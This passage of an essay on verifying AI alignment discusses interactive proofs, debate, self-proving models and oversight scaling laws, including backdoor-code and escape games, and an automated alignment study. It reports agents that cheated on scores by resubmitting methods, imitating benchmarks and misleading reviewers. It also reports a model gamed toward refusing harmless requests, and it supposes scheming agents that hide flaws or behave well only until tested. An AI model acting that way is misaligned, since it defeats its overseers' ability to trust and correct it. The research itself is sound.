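Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that restricting systems in this way helps only temporarily. A single fixed system may be verifiable, but no general algorithm can determine whether a verified system will still be safe after it modifies itself. Verifying a system would therefore not automatically verify the systems it builds.

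The objection is sound, but like the original theorem, it applies only to arbitrary modifications. The company could examine each new agent from scratch, or accept only changes that come with a proof, as in Amin's scheme. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions workable but says they make the system less general. For a coding agent, that loss seems acceptable.

The company's main obstacle is that it lacks a precise formula for the intended goal to verify its agent against. The two theorems matter less, because the agent at release is one particular set of weights.

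### Situations nobody can safely try

The company can recover from one insecure web page, but it might not recover if it gave the agent irrevocable control over every patient's records and the agent misused it. The most direct test would be to hand over that control and see what happened, but if the agent failed the test, it would cause the harm the test was meant to prevent.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Someone who trains an AI to make money can start it on a virtual trading account and then move it to a real one. Each stage is more informative and somewhat riskier, but a loss is survivable. With a very capable AI whose goals are in doubt, the final stage could be a catastrophe, and nobody could retrain the system afterwards.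 Safer substitutes, such as having humans grade the AI's research, are less reliable because research that looks good to the graders may not be good.

The company could stage a false opportunity instead, but the agent may recognise it as a test. Even if the imitation is perfect, it may be too expensive to repeat often enough to catch an agent that rarely acts. Suppose the company stages 20 false opportunities and the agent later meets 1,000 real ones. An agent that seizes 1% of its opportunities at random has an 18% chance of acting on at least one of the false ones, but a more than 99.99% chance of acting on at least one of the real ones.

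If the company could read the agent's goal from its internals, it could use that goal to predict what the agent would do in situations too dangerous to test, such as being given much more power. The prediction could still be wrong, but the company would no longer be extrapolating from good behaviour that agents with very different goals can share. Nobody can currently read a model's goals this way, and a sufficiently advanced agent might think in concepts that people can't follow without help from other AI systems.

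Some people expect good behaviour to carry over anyway. One reader of the note replied that AI progress has been "very continuous though rapid", with smaller gaps between models because releases are more frequent. Each new agent would then differ only slightly from one with a long record in real use. Some evidence also suggests that good behaviour spreads beyond the cases in training, as it did when Tice and colleagues trained models on extra stories about well-behaved AI.

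Those were small models choosing between written options, so they show little about a powerful agent with a real opportunity. The argument from gradual progress is stronger. Small steps make the second premise more plausible, because last month's agent did nearly the same work as this month's. They support the third much less, because an agent waiting for its chance will behave well at every step until the chance comes.

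The same difficulty arises with people. Nobody can test how a person would use absolute power before granting it, and dictators have often abused it. Societies rely on conscience to prevent most crime, but they can survive its failures.

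## Letting a weaker verifier question a stronger agent

The company can't safely test what its agent would do with irrevocable control over every patient's records, but it can question the agent about each piece of work before using it. The agent's answers to ordinary questions are weak evidence, but in an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover in a way that is very likely to expose a false claim, however clever the prover is. The verifier can be much weaker than the prover and doesn't need to follow how the prover reached its answers, so the method works even if the prover's reasoning can't be read.

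The rules for the questioning must meet two conditions, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that any prover, even one that knows the rules and has unlimited computing power, has at most a small probability of convincing the verifier of a false claim. The verifier may keep only the outcomes of its coin tosses secret.

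### Twenty coin tosses

A graph is a set of points, some of which have lines between them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose an agent has mapped two computer networks, G and H, and claims that they are not isomorphic. If they were, the agent could prove it by giving the relabelling. Showing that no relabelling exists is harder, since there are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to relabel a hundred points. The verifier can check the claim like this:

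1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph the result came from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new relabelling, and the verifier rejects the claim if the prover ever answers wrongly.

If the two graphs are not isomorphic, the relabelled graph matches only one of them, and a powerful enough prover can always say which. If they are isomorphic, a random relabelling of G looks exactly like a random relabelling of H, so the prover can only guess and survives each round with probability 1/2. It survives 20 rounds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576.

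*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that a verifier that follows these rules learns nothing except that the claim is true. The verifier already knew the right answer to every question it asked. It ends up almost certain that the networks differ, but does not know how the agent could tell. If the agent could read the verifier's coin tosses, perhaps because both run on the same computer, the agent could pass every round even if its claim were false.

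### What a weak verifier can check

The theorem IP = PSPACE shows how far this method extends. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof in which the verifier's running time grows at most as a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if it needs exponentially more time. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that the two classes are the same. For example, PSPACE includes the problem of deciding which player wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both play perfectly, so a verifier that could never search all the possible games could still check a prover's answer.

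A small counting problem illustrates the main technique. Let f(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y* − *xy*, which equals 1 if *x* or *y* is 1 and 0 if both are 0. The prover claims that three of the four possible inputs give 1. The verifier asks for a formula for g(*x*) = f(*x*, 0) + f(*x*, 1). An honest prover sends g(*x*) = *x* + 1, and the verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 3. The verifier then picks a random number, say 5, and computes f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 5 + 1 = 6, which equals g(5).

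A prover that claimed a total of 4 would have to send a false line for g. Two different lines cross at most once, so checking at a number picked at random from a large range would almost certainly expose the false line. With 200 variables there are about 10⁶⁰ inputs, but the verifier needs only 200 rounds, one per variable.

This applies directly to checking software. Model checking determines whether a system's design satisfies a formal property, such as never showing a result to a stranger. *iSMC* (2026) notes that an important version of this problem is in PSPACE and therefore has an interactive proof. However, Shamir's theorem doesn't limit an honest prover's work, which could be impossibly large. Later "doubly-efficient" proofs keep the prover's work realistic and the verifier's much smaller, but they cover fewer problems.

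### Checking a successor's actions one at a time

Interactive proofs seem to offer a way around the Löbian obstacle, which prevents a creator from proving in advance that everything its successor does will be good. The creator could let the successor propose actions and block each action until the successor had proved interactively that the action was good. The creator wouldn't have to predict the successor or trust its motives, because interactive proofs are sound even when the prover is dishonest.

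Like a formal proof, though, an interactive proof needs a precise claim, and neither "this action is good" nor "this agent pursues the company's goal" is precise enough. Before an agent could prove either claim, someone would have to write down a procedure that would settle it given enough time.

One way to relax this requirement is to let the procedure consult people. It could include asking a security engineer whether a step is acceptable, which treats the engineer's judgment as a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. However, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box. The counting example suggests why, since its verifier put 5 into a formula whose inputs were supposed to be 0 or 1. An engineer can say whether a program is acceptable with or without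 a feature, but not whether it is acceptable when the feature has the value 5.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) recovers part of the result for robust computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the black box's answers change. Suppose a report's conclusion rests on 10,000 human judgments and would stay the same if up to 1% of them were wrong. To reach a false conclusion, the prover has to misreport more than 100 judgments. A verifier that picks 300 of the questions at random and asks people to answer them will catch at least one lie about 95% of the time.

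The security of a program isn't robust in this way. If one of the clinic website's 10,000 pages shows results to strangers, the website is insecure, and a random check of 300 pages has only a 3% chance of including that page. Chen and her co-authors suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps with honest mistakes, but if five people judge every page, a dishonest prover still needs to misreport only three answers about one page.

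### Two agents that argue against each other

Debate gets around the black-box problem by adding a second prover with the opposite interest. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two agents on a zero-sum game. Each agent answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The proposal relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving et al. say that only experiments can show where this holds.

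*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example close to the company's case. One agent submits a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value. The first agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a step that relies on a software library, saying the library doesn't behave as claimed. The first agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the debate by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the program.

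The judge sees only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments, but that path is informative because each debater had an incentive to choose its strongest reply. Suppose one debater claims that there are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. Its opponent disagrees, so the first debater must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. The opponent says which half contains the error, and they repeat the process on that half. After about 30 halvings, they disagree about one number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

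With optimal play, debates like this can settle any problem in PSPACE, as interactive proofs can. Unlike Shamir's theorem, this result holds when the judge is a black box, because the judge only has to answer the last question. But it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues also object that debate needs two equally capable agents, one of them truthful, which may not be realistic. If the company used two copies of its coding agent, their abilities would match, but both would probably have any unwanted goal, and they might cooperate to deceive the judge.

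### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater with ordinary computing power can exploit the rules by making an "obfuscated argument". The debater splits an easy question into hard ones, so that its opponent knows the argument contains a flaw but can't find it.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none contains a factor. To win, the opponent has to name a range that does, which requires progress on factoring the number, and that is infeasible with known methods on ordinary computers. Every range the judge checks will probably contain no factor, as the dishonest debater said.

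Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that obfuscation emerged naturally in earlier experiments, which suggests that debaters may start using it without any special cunning. A coding agent could obfuscate by spreading a flaw across hundreds of functions that each look harmless. An honest reviewer might be sure from the program's behaviour that something was wrong and still lose the debate.

### Writing the whole argument out

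In doubly-efficient debate, the protocol from the 2023 paper, one debater writes out its complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater points to a step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win with a realistic amount of computing power, even if its opponent's is unlimited. If human judgments were perfectly consistent, the number of judgments needed would stay the same however long the argument was.

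Since people disagree, the debaters in a second version predict how human raters will judge. Suppose one debater says that three-quarters of raters would call a study flawed. If the other disputes this, the judge polls raters, and the first debater wins if the real share is close enough to three-quarters. The guarantee depends on a number K that limits how sensitive the final answer is to the individual judgments. If the probabilities of those judgments all shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K points. When this condition holds, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can make the outcome more reliable by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

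The number of human judgments grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Still, with K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million samples to check one disputed step. That figure comes from a formula in a proof, which wasn't meant to estimate how many samples are needed in practice, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer.

This version of debate assumes that the debaters can predict human judgment accurately and that a person with enough time could check the whole written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* warns that the version of an argument that people can judge may be too long to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is short. To produce the human version, the coding agent would have to document every part of the program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

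### Letting the opponent be uncertain

Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, doesn't require the second debater to find the flaw. Its authors revised the paper in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how probable it is that each subclaim is true.
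3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

If Alice gets the direction of Bob's error right, she earns a reward proportional to the error, and Bob loses the same amount. In every round but the last, the error is the difference between Bob's earlier probability and the one his new estimates imply. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human judgment.

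Suppose Alice's ten ranges cover everything up to the square root of the 600-digit number, so exactly one of them contains a factor. Bob doesn't know which, so he gives each range a 90% chance of being empty, though he is certain that one of them isn't. Alice doesn't know either, so she can find a range where his estimate is badly wrong only by luck. She earns very little, and Bob keeps his overall verdict that the number isn't prime.

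The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how sensitive it is to errors, provided that she can answer all her own subclaims. It also guarantees that if Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not too much more computing power than she has can limit her average reward to that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small allowance. An Alice who is right about 60% of the questions therefore earns little more than 60% of the guaranteed reward. Training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium should produce an Alice who nearly always answers correctly.

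The number ρ is defined so that if each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. But if a program is secure only when all ten of its parts are secure, an error about any part can overturn the conclusion, so ρ is 10. If each claim splits into ten subclaims over three levels, the debaters would need on the order of 4³ = 64 debates to get a useful training signal in the first case and 10³ = 1,000 in the second. The argument also contains 1,000 basic claims, so in the second case debate would be no more efficient than checking every one.

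Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could supply many overlapping tests, so that its case doesn't depend on any one of them. That seems reasonable for ordinary bugs, but it brings back the problem of flaws that no test covers. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so it permits a rare insecure program. Finally, the theorem shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The proof uses the correct answers to construct him, so in practice training has to find him some other way.

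### Answers that come with proofs

For questions with precise answers, one agent may be enough. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, define a self-proving model as one that gives an answer and then convinces a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. People write the verifier by hand for each kind of task and prove it sound.

Amit and colleagues trained a small model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, which a model can prove with the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side, which equals 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers.

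A benchmark score measures a model's average accuracy, so a user can't rely on it to check a particular answer. Here the verifier's soundness guarantee limits the probability of accepting a wrong answer, say to at most 1%, for every question and every model, including one trained to deceive. Only the rate at which the model convinces the verifier is an average over questions. If that rate is 95%, at least 94% of the model's answers are correct. The user can reject any answer that comes without a valid proof.

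Proving that every answer is correct doesn't prove what the agent's goal is. A scheming agent could prove all its greatest common divisors correct and wait for a task that has no verifier. When several answers are correct, it could also choose the one that suits its own purposes. For example, it could write a program that satisfies the written security requirement but sends patients' names to an outsider. But if a sound verifier checks a requirement before every program goes live, the agent can't violate that requirement whatever its goal is, so the company needs to know less about the goal.

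### How weak judges do in practice

Irving and colleagues tested debate in 2018 with a very weak judge, a classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% without a debate to 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it. With four pixels, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Persuasive sentences can mislead a judge in ways that pixels can't, so these gains may not carry over to arguments in words.

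In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and their co-authors had language models of different strengths play four games in which an overseer tries to defeat an opponent. They rated the models with Elo scores, the system used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. For general ability, they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. They then fitted lines to the results and estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer.

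| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates assume intermediate overseers, each supervising the next, wherever that would help, and they fall further as the gap grows. Debate has the highest estimate, but 51.7% is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, and stronger debaters were no better at winning on the main set. A model trained specifically to judge might therefore be accurate even when the debaters are very persuasive.

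Backdoor Code is closest to the company's problem. The attacker had to write a program that passed its original tests but gave a wrong output on an input of the attacker's choosing, and the overseer had to notice. More capable attackers won more often only because more of their backdoors worked; the working ones were no better hidden. The 10% estimate also looks pessimistic compared with the game results, since even the strongest attackers won little more than half the time against the weakest overseers. However, Engels and colleagues say that many of the backdoors would be obvious to a person, and real attacks can spread across several files. They also told the models to be deceptive, and a model with its own reasons to deceive might do so differently.

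Human judges make mistakes too. In the graph protocol, each round halves the chance of error because the coin tosses are independent, but a person with a blind spot in the first round will probably still have it in the twentieth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to allow for this by modelling a fallible reviewer without assuming independent rounds. It also cites a 2024 experiment in which training a model to convince a weaker verifier made its solutions easier for people to check in limited time. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is more pessimistic about debate.

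### A program, a report or a goal

These methods are most useful to the company for checking a particular program. A proof can cover a formal requirement such as the ownership check. For requirements that depend on judgment, such as whether an error message reveals too much, the company could have a second agent argue that the program is flawed. Anybody can confirm a real flaw once the second agent finds it, but if it finds none, the company learns much less, since the program may still have a flaw that neither agent can find.

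The company could also check parts of the creator's report on the agent's training. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes earlier work on a "proof of learning", which certifies that a model came from particular data and training settings, and a "proof of inference", which certifies that an output came from a particular model. Together, these could stop a creator from describing one training run and delivering the result of another. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) extends interactive proofs to statistical claims about a model, such as how closely its stated probabilities match actual outcomes. A conclusion that rests on many separate results can also be robust enough for the spot checks that Chen and colleagues describe. But even if a creator proves every figure in its report, it may have tested the agent on the wrong tasks.

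The agent's goal is the hardest of the three to verify. The company could set up a debate on whether the agent will always protect patients' data, and a strong opponent might propose a task on which the agent fails. The company could then run the task to check. This would let a system better than the company's staff at finding unsuspected faults do the searching. But a scheming agent that recognised the task as a test would pass, and the opponent would lose the debate even though it was right.

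Irving and colleagues observe that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if the coin is never revealed. The agent's goal is similarly hidden as long as nobody can interpret its internals. The debaters can argue about the programs it has already written, which the judge can inspect, but an agent with a different goal might have written the same programs.

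## An experiment in which one model aligned a stronger one

If nobody can read an agent's goal, its creator has to rely on measurable behaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well this works when the creator is an AI. For most of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 trained much weaker models with public weights. In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which was slightly stronger than Sonnet 5.

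### Ten failures in small models

The researchers chose ten well-studied failures and, for each, a model with two to seven billion parameters that had much room to improve. Five Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how it performed. If a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and submitted it for scoring. Agents submitted the whole model instead of its predictions, which closed a loophole that agents had exploited in the April study.

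Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The agents knew their names but never saw the test questions. If a model's score on a benchmark rises from B to S, and a perfect score is 1, the share of the safety gap it closes is

(S − B)/(1 − B).

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises a method that does poorly on one benchmark. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%.

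| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
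| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The model knew that the capital of Australia is Canberra, but might give a different answer if a user offered a tip for one. To reduce this kind of deception, the winning agent recorded the model's answers to plain questions and trained it to give the same answers under pressure. It also wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, which taught the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The model already had the right answers, so the method didn't need a more knowledgeable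 teacher, which is encouraging for a creator weaker than the agent it trains.

The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. The top-ranked method beat the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large and reduced nearly every failure in audits with Petri, the automated auditing tool. Nobody had used Petri to choose among these methods, so the audits were a separate test.

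The audits sometimes showed a much smaller improvement than the benchmarks did. Petri's judge scored each failure from 1 (safest) to 10. The winning method against deception lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way to 1, and did no better than a mid-ranked method. The winning method against prompt injection lowered it from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way.

To protect the models' general abilities, the researchers rejected methods that clearly lowered scores in school maths, general knowledge or instruction-following. This check used only 200 or 300 questions per subject, so it could miss a drop of around 11 percentage points. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A later version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a narrower title and says the methods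 "largely" preserve capability.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, 28 researchers proposed 30 training methods for seven of the ten failures. They averaged two and a half years of experience in technical AI safety, had each published on at least one of the ten failures, and had up to eight hours per method. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead.

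According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception on average over several runs, while the human proposals closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, because the people never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents could learn from roughly 150 scored methods per failure, and the best of that many noisy scores tends to overstate how well the method works. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the safety score and passed the capability check, though a round or two of corrections might have changed that. The researchers add that staff at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have had better ideas.

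The researchers think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

### Sonnet 5 trains Opus 4.8

In the final experiment, the creator, Sonnet 5, was the weaker model. It scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the paper gives 158 for the checkpoint of Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. Anthropic had already given this checkpoint some supervised training with alignment-relevant data, but not most of its usual alignment training.

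Sonnet 5 had to reduce ten failures at once. It could create training data but couldn't change the training method. The score came from a Petri audit instead of public benchmarks.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples that Sonnet 5 built from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap between the checkpoint's audit score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%, so Sonnet 5's best solution achieved about nine-tenths of the measured improvement from full training.

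Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. The comparison favors the solution, since production training has to do much more than improve one audit. But the small dataset makes verification easier, because one person spending a minute on each of the 2,400 examples could read them all in a 40-hour week.

### How the audit produced its score

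The paper's appendix illustrates the audit with two similar runs, in which Opus 4.8 agents trained open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each submitted model went through 548 adversarial conversations, and a judge rated it on ten kinds of harm. The overall score was the share of the ten on which the model improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of those improvements. If a model closed half the gap on nine of them and didn't improve on the tenth, its score would be 0.9 × 50% = 45%.

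A model can raise this score without becoming safer, so the researchers rejected submissions under four further rules:

| Reason for rejection | Why the score alone isn't enough |
|---|---|
| The model writes more gibberish | The judge finds nothing harmful in gibberish |
| It mentions being tested more often | It may behave well only in tests |
| One kind of harm gets significantly worse | Gains elsewhere can outweigh the loss |
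| It refuses more harmless requests | Refusing everything looks safe |

In the run on the 32-billion-parameter model, the rule on refusals accounted for 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the gap but refused too many harmless requests, while the best acceptable one closed 21.6%. Without the rule, the agents would have delivered the overcautious model. Researchers can write such rules only for the ways of gaming an audit that they foresee, as they did here.

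The rule on tests covers only what the model writes, so a model like GPT-5.5, which recognises audits but rarely mentions them, could satisfy it.

The appendix doesn't name the auditor or the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled both roles in the study's main audits. If it also did so here, Claude models chose the data, learned from it, conducted the audit and graded the result, so a blind spot they share could go undetected at all four stages.

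### What the 65% verified

The experiment is good evidence that a model can quickly find data that improves a slightly stronger model's behaviour in a demanding audit, but much weaker evidence about the stronger model's goal.

Sonnet 5 optimised the same audit that supplied its final score. In the main study, the researchers tested agents that had only one measure to improve. Three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and the typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its benchmark. But on three other benchmarks, the winning methods changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A Petri audit is more varied than one benchmark, so its results may carry over better, but the paper reports no separate test of the trained checkpoint. When Anthropic released Petri, it said that Petri's metrics don't fully capture what it wants from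 models.

Choosing the best of 50 attempts can also inflate the result. If all 50 were equally good and the audit's random error had a standard deviation of three points, the winner would on average score almost seven points too high, about the difference between 65% and 72%. A fresh audit of the winner would remove this bias.

The difference in capability was small too. At the recent pace of progress, two points on the index amount to about seven weeks, and the uncertainty in Sonnet 5's score is larger than two points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a creator that can't follow what its agent is doing.

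The checkpoint's earlier training probably made the job easier. When the researchers restricted agents in the main study to ordinary fine-tuning, which let them vary little except the data, the best method closed 4.5% of the sycophancy gap in a two-billion-parameter model. Without that restriction, the agents closed 26.4%. Sonnet 5 could also vary only the data, but it closed 65%. The 4.5% and 65% scores measure different things, but the contrast is consistent with the checkpoint having already learned much of the desired behaviour and needing only some examples to bring it out.

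The intended goal was only the absence of ten known failures. The appendix lists them as deception, misinformation, concealing uncertainty, sycophancy, emotional reliance on the model, and five kinds of harmful content (hate or harassment, self-harm, sexual material, danger to children, and help with causing harm). If the Opus 4.8 run used this list, it left out power seeking and reward hacking, the two failures from the main study that bear most directly on hidden goals. A coding agent that skips ownership checks whenever the tests don't cover them could get a perfect score, and so could a scheming agent that recognised the audit.

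### Whether the creators cheated

A high score means little if the creator cheated to get it. After the ten main runs, Claude models scanned the agents' complete records, including their chains of thought. Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones and confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), or about four per run.

In most of the cheating cases (26), agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten cases, they made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. Some cases fell into two categories. Only one attempt, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none was among the methods that the researchers reported.

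All 1,601 cases come from the main runs, in which Opus 4.8 was the creator. The paper gives no cheating rate for Sonnet 5's work on the checkpoint. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, so if the monitor missed half, the true rate was nearly 5%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

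If nobody could read the creators' reasoning, some cheating would still leave evidence. Two submissions of the same method would have matching code, and a reviewer could compare training data with the benchmark it resembles. But a misleading description could look just like an honest one, because the reviewer couldn't see why the agent worded it that way.

Cheating of this kind doesn't prove that a creator wants a misaligned successor. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact writes that it is still unclear how far agents' extreme efforts to raise a score reflect underlying misalignment. Whatever the creator's motive, the people relying on the creator would have a wrong score for the agent it trained.

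### Three problems the researchers expect

Chen, Wen and Kirchner expect three problems as AI systems do more of this work. The first is that some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, so the creator has nothing to optimise. They suggest training a model to forecast the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations, and building tools that turn a few transcripts of a new failure into a full test.

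Alignment work may also slow down. With 30-minute training runs, an agent can try at most 96 methods in 48 hours. If a failure shows up only after two days of continuous work, it can test only one method in that time. The researchers therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. A model that predicted which experiments were likely to succeed could save some of that time.

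A creator might still cheat more skilfully than the agents in this study, which weren't trying hard to avoid detection. One that cared more about its reward might manipulate the evaluation or tamper with the scores. The researchers recommend stronger monitoring and training creators to reason in ways that reveal what they are doing. Such training works only while people or trusted models can read that reasoning.

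They also accept that their results may not extend to research whose quality is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating such research could lead people to believe a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is scheming.

### A stronger test

A more demanding experiment would use a checkpoint with no alignment training and a much less capable creator. Before the creator started, an outside team would plant an unwanted goal in some copies of the checkpoint, as in an auditing game, without telling the creator what the goal was or which copies had it. The creator would try to align them all. For comparison, other copies would be trained on the same number of examples, drawn at random from public datasets.

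The outside team would then look for the planted goal in new scenarios, using an auditor and a judge from a different developer. If copies that passed the creator's own audit still had the goal, the creator would have improved the behaviour it measured without removing the goal behind it. The team would repeat the search after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, because the August study didn't test whether its improvements last through such training.

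The same experiment could measure how much the check on the creator depends on readable reasoning. The team would run the cheating monitor on the same records with the chains of thought and then without them, and count how many cases it missed without them.

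## Combining the evidence over successive generations

The August study ended after one model had aligned another. If the new model trains its own successor, and that successor trains the next, each release depends on a judgement that an earlier system helped to make. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, describes how such a chain might work. Many copies of agent N and a team of human researchers study how to align agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which is a calibrated estimate of

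P(agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).

Estimates are calibrated if, among agents given a 95% chance of not scheming, about 95% aren't scheming. If the estimate for agent N+1 is high enough, the developer releases it, and it then helps to assess agent N+2. The plan needs a first agent that isn't scheming and steps small enough that each agent can do the research required to align the next.

If the company wants its coding agent to train a replacement, the assessment must also cover whether anyone can judge the agent's safety research well enough to assess the replacement. An agent could write secure programs for years without giving the company any evidence about whether people can judge its safety research.

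### Why a careful assessment can still be wrong

Two dangers are easy to see. A scheming agent might sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, in which case the developer would at least know. Bowkis and colleagues set both aside. They argue that an assessment can be badly wrong even when no agent is scheming and everyone believes the work has succeeded:

1. Nobody can directly measure whether an advanced agent is aligned. Researchers measure substitutes, such as honesty in a test, and then judge what the results imply.
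2. The results share assumptions and methods, so combining them takes a further judgement about how likely they are to be wrong together.
3. People are systematically bad at these judgements, and agents that learn from people's feedback will make errors that people don't notice.
4. Developers can't safely discover such errors by releasing the agent and seeing what happens.

The first two premises concern what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is unreliable. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model with a planted goal reveals about a much larger model. Recognising a bus in a photograph is also a fuzzy task, but it is easy to supervise.

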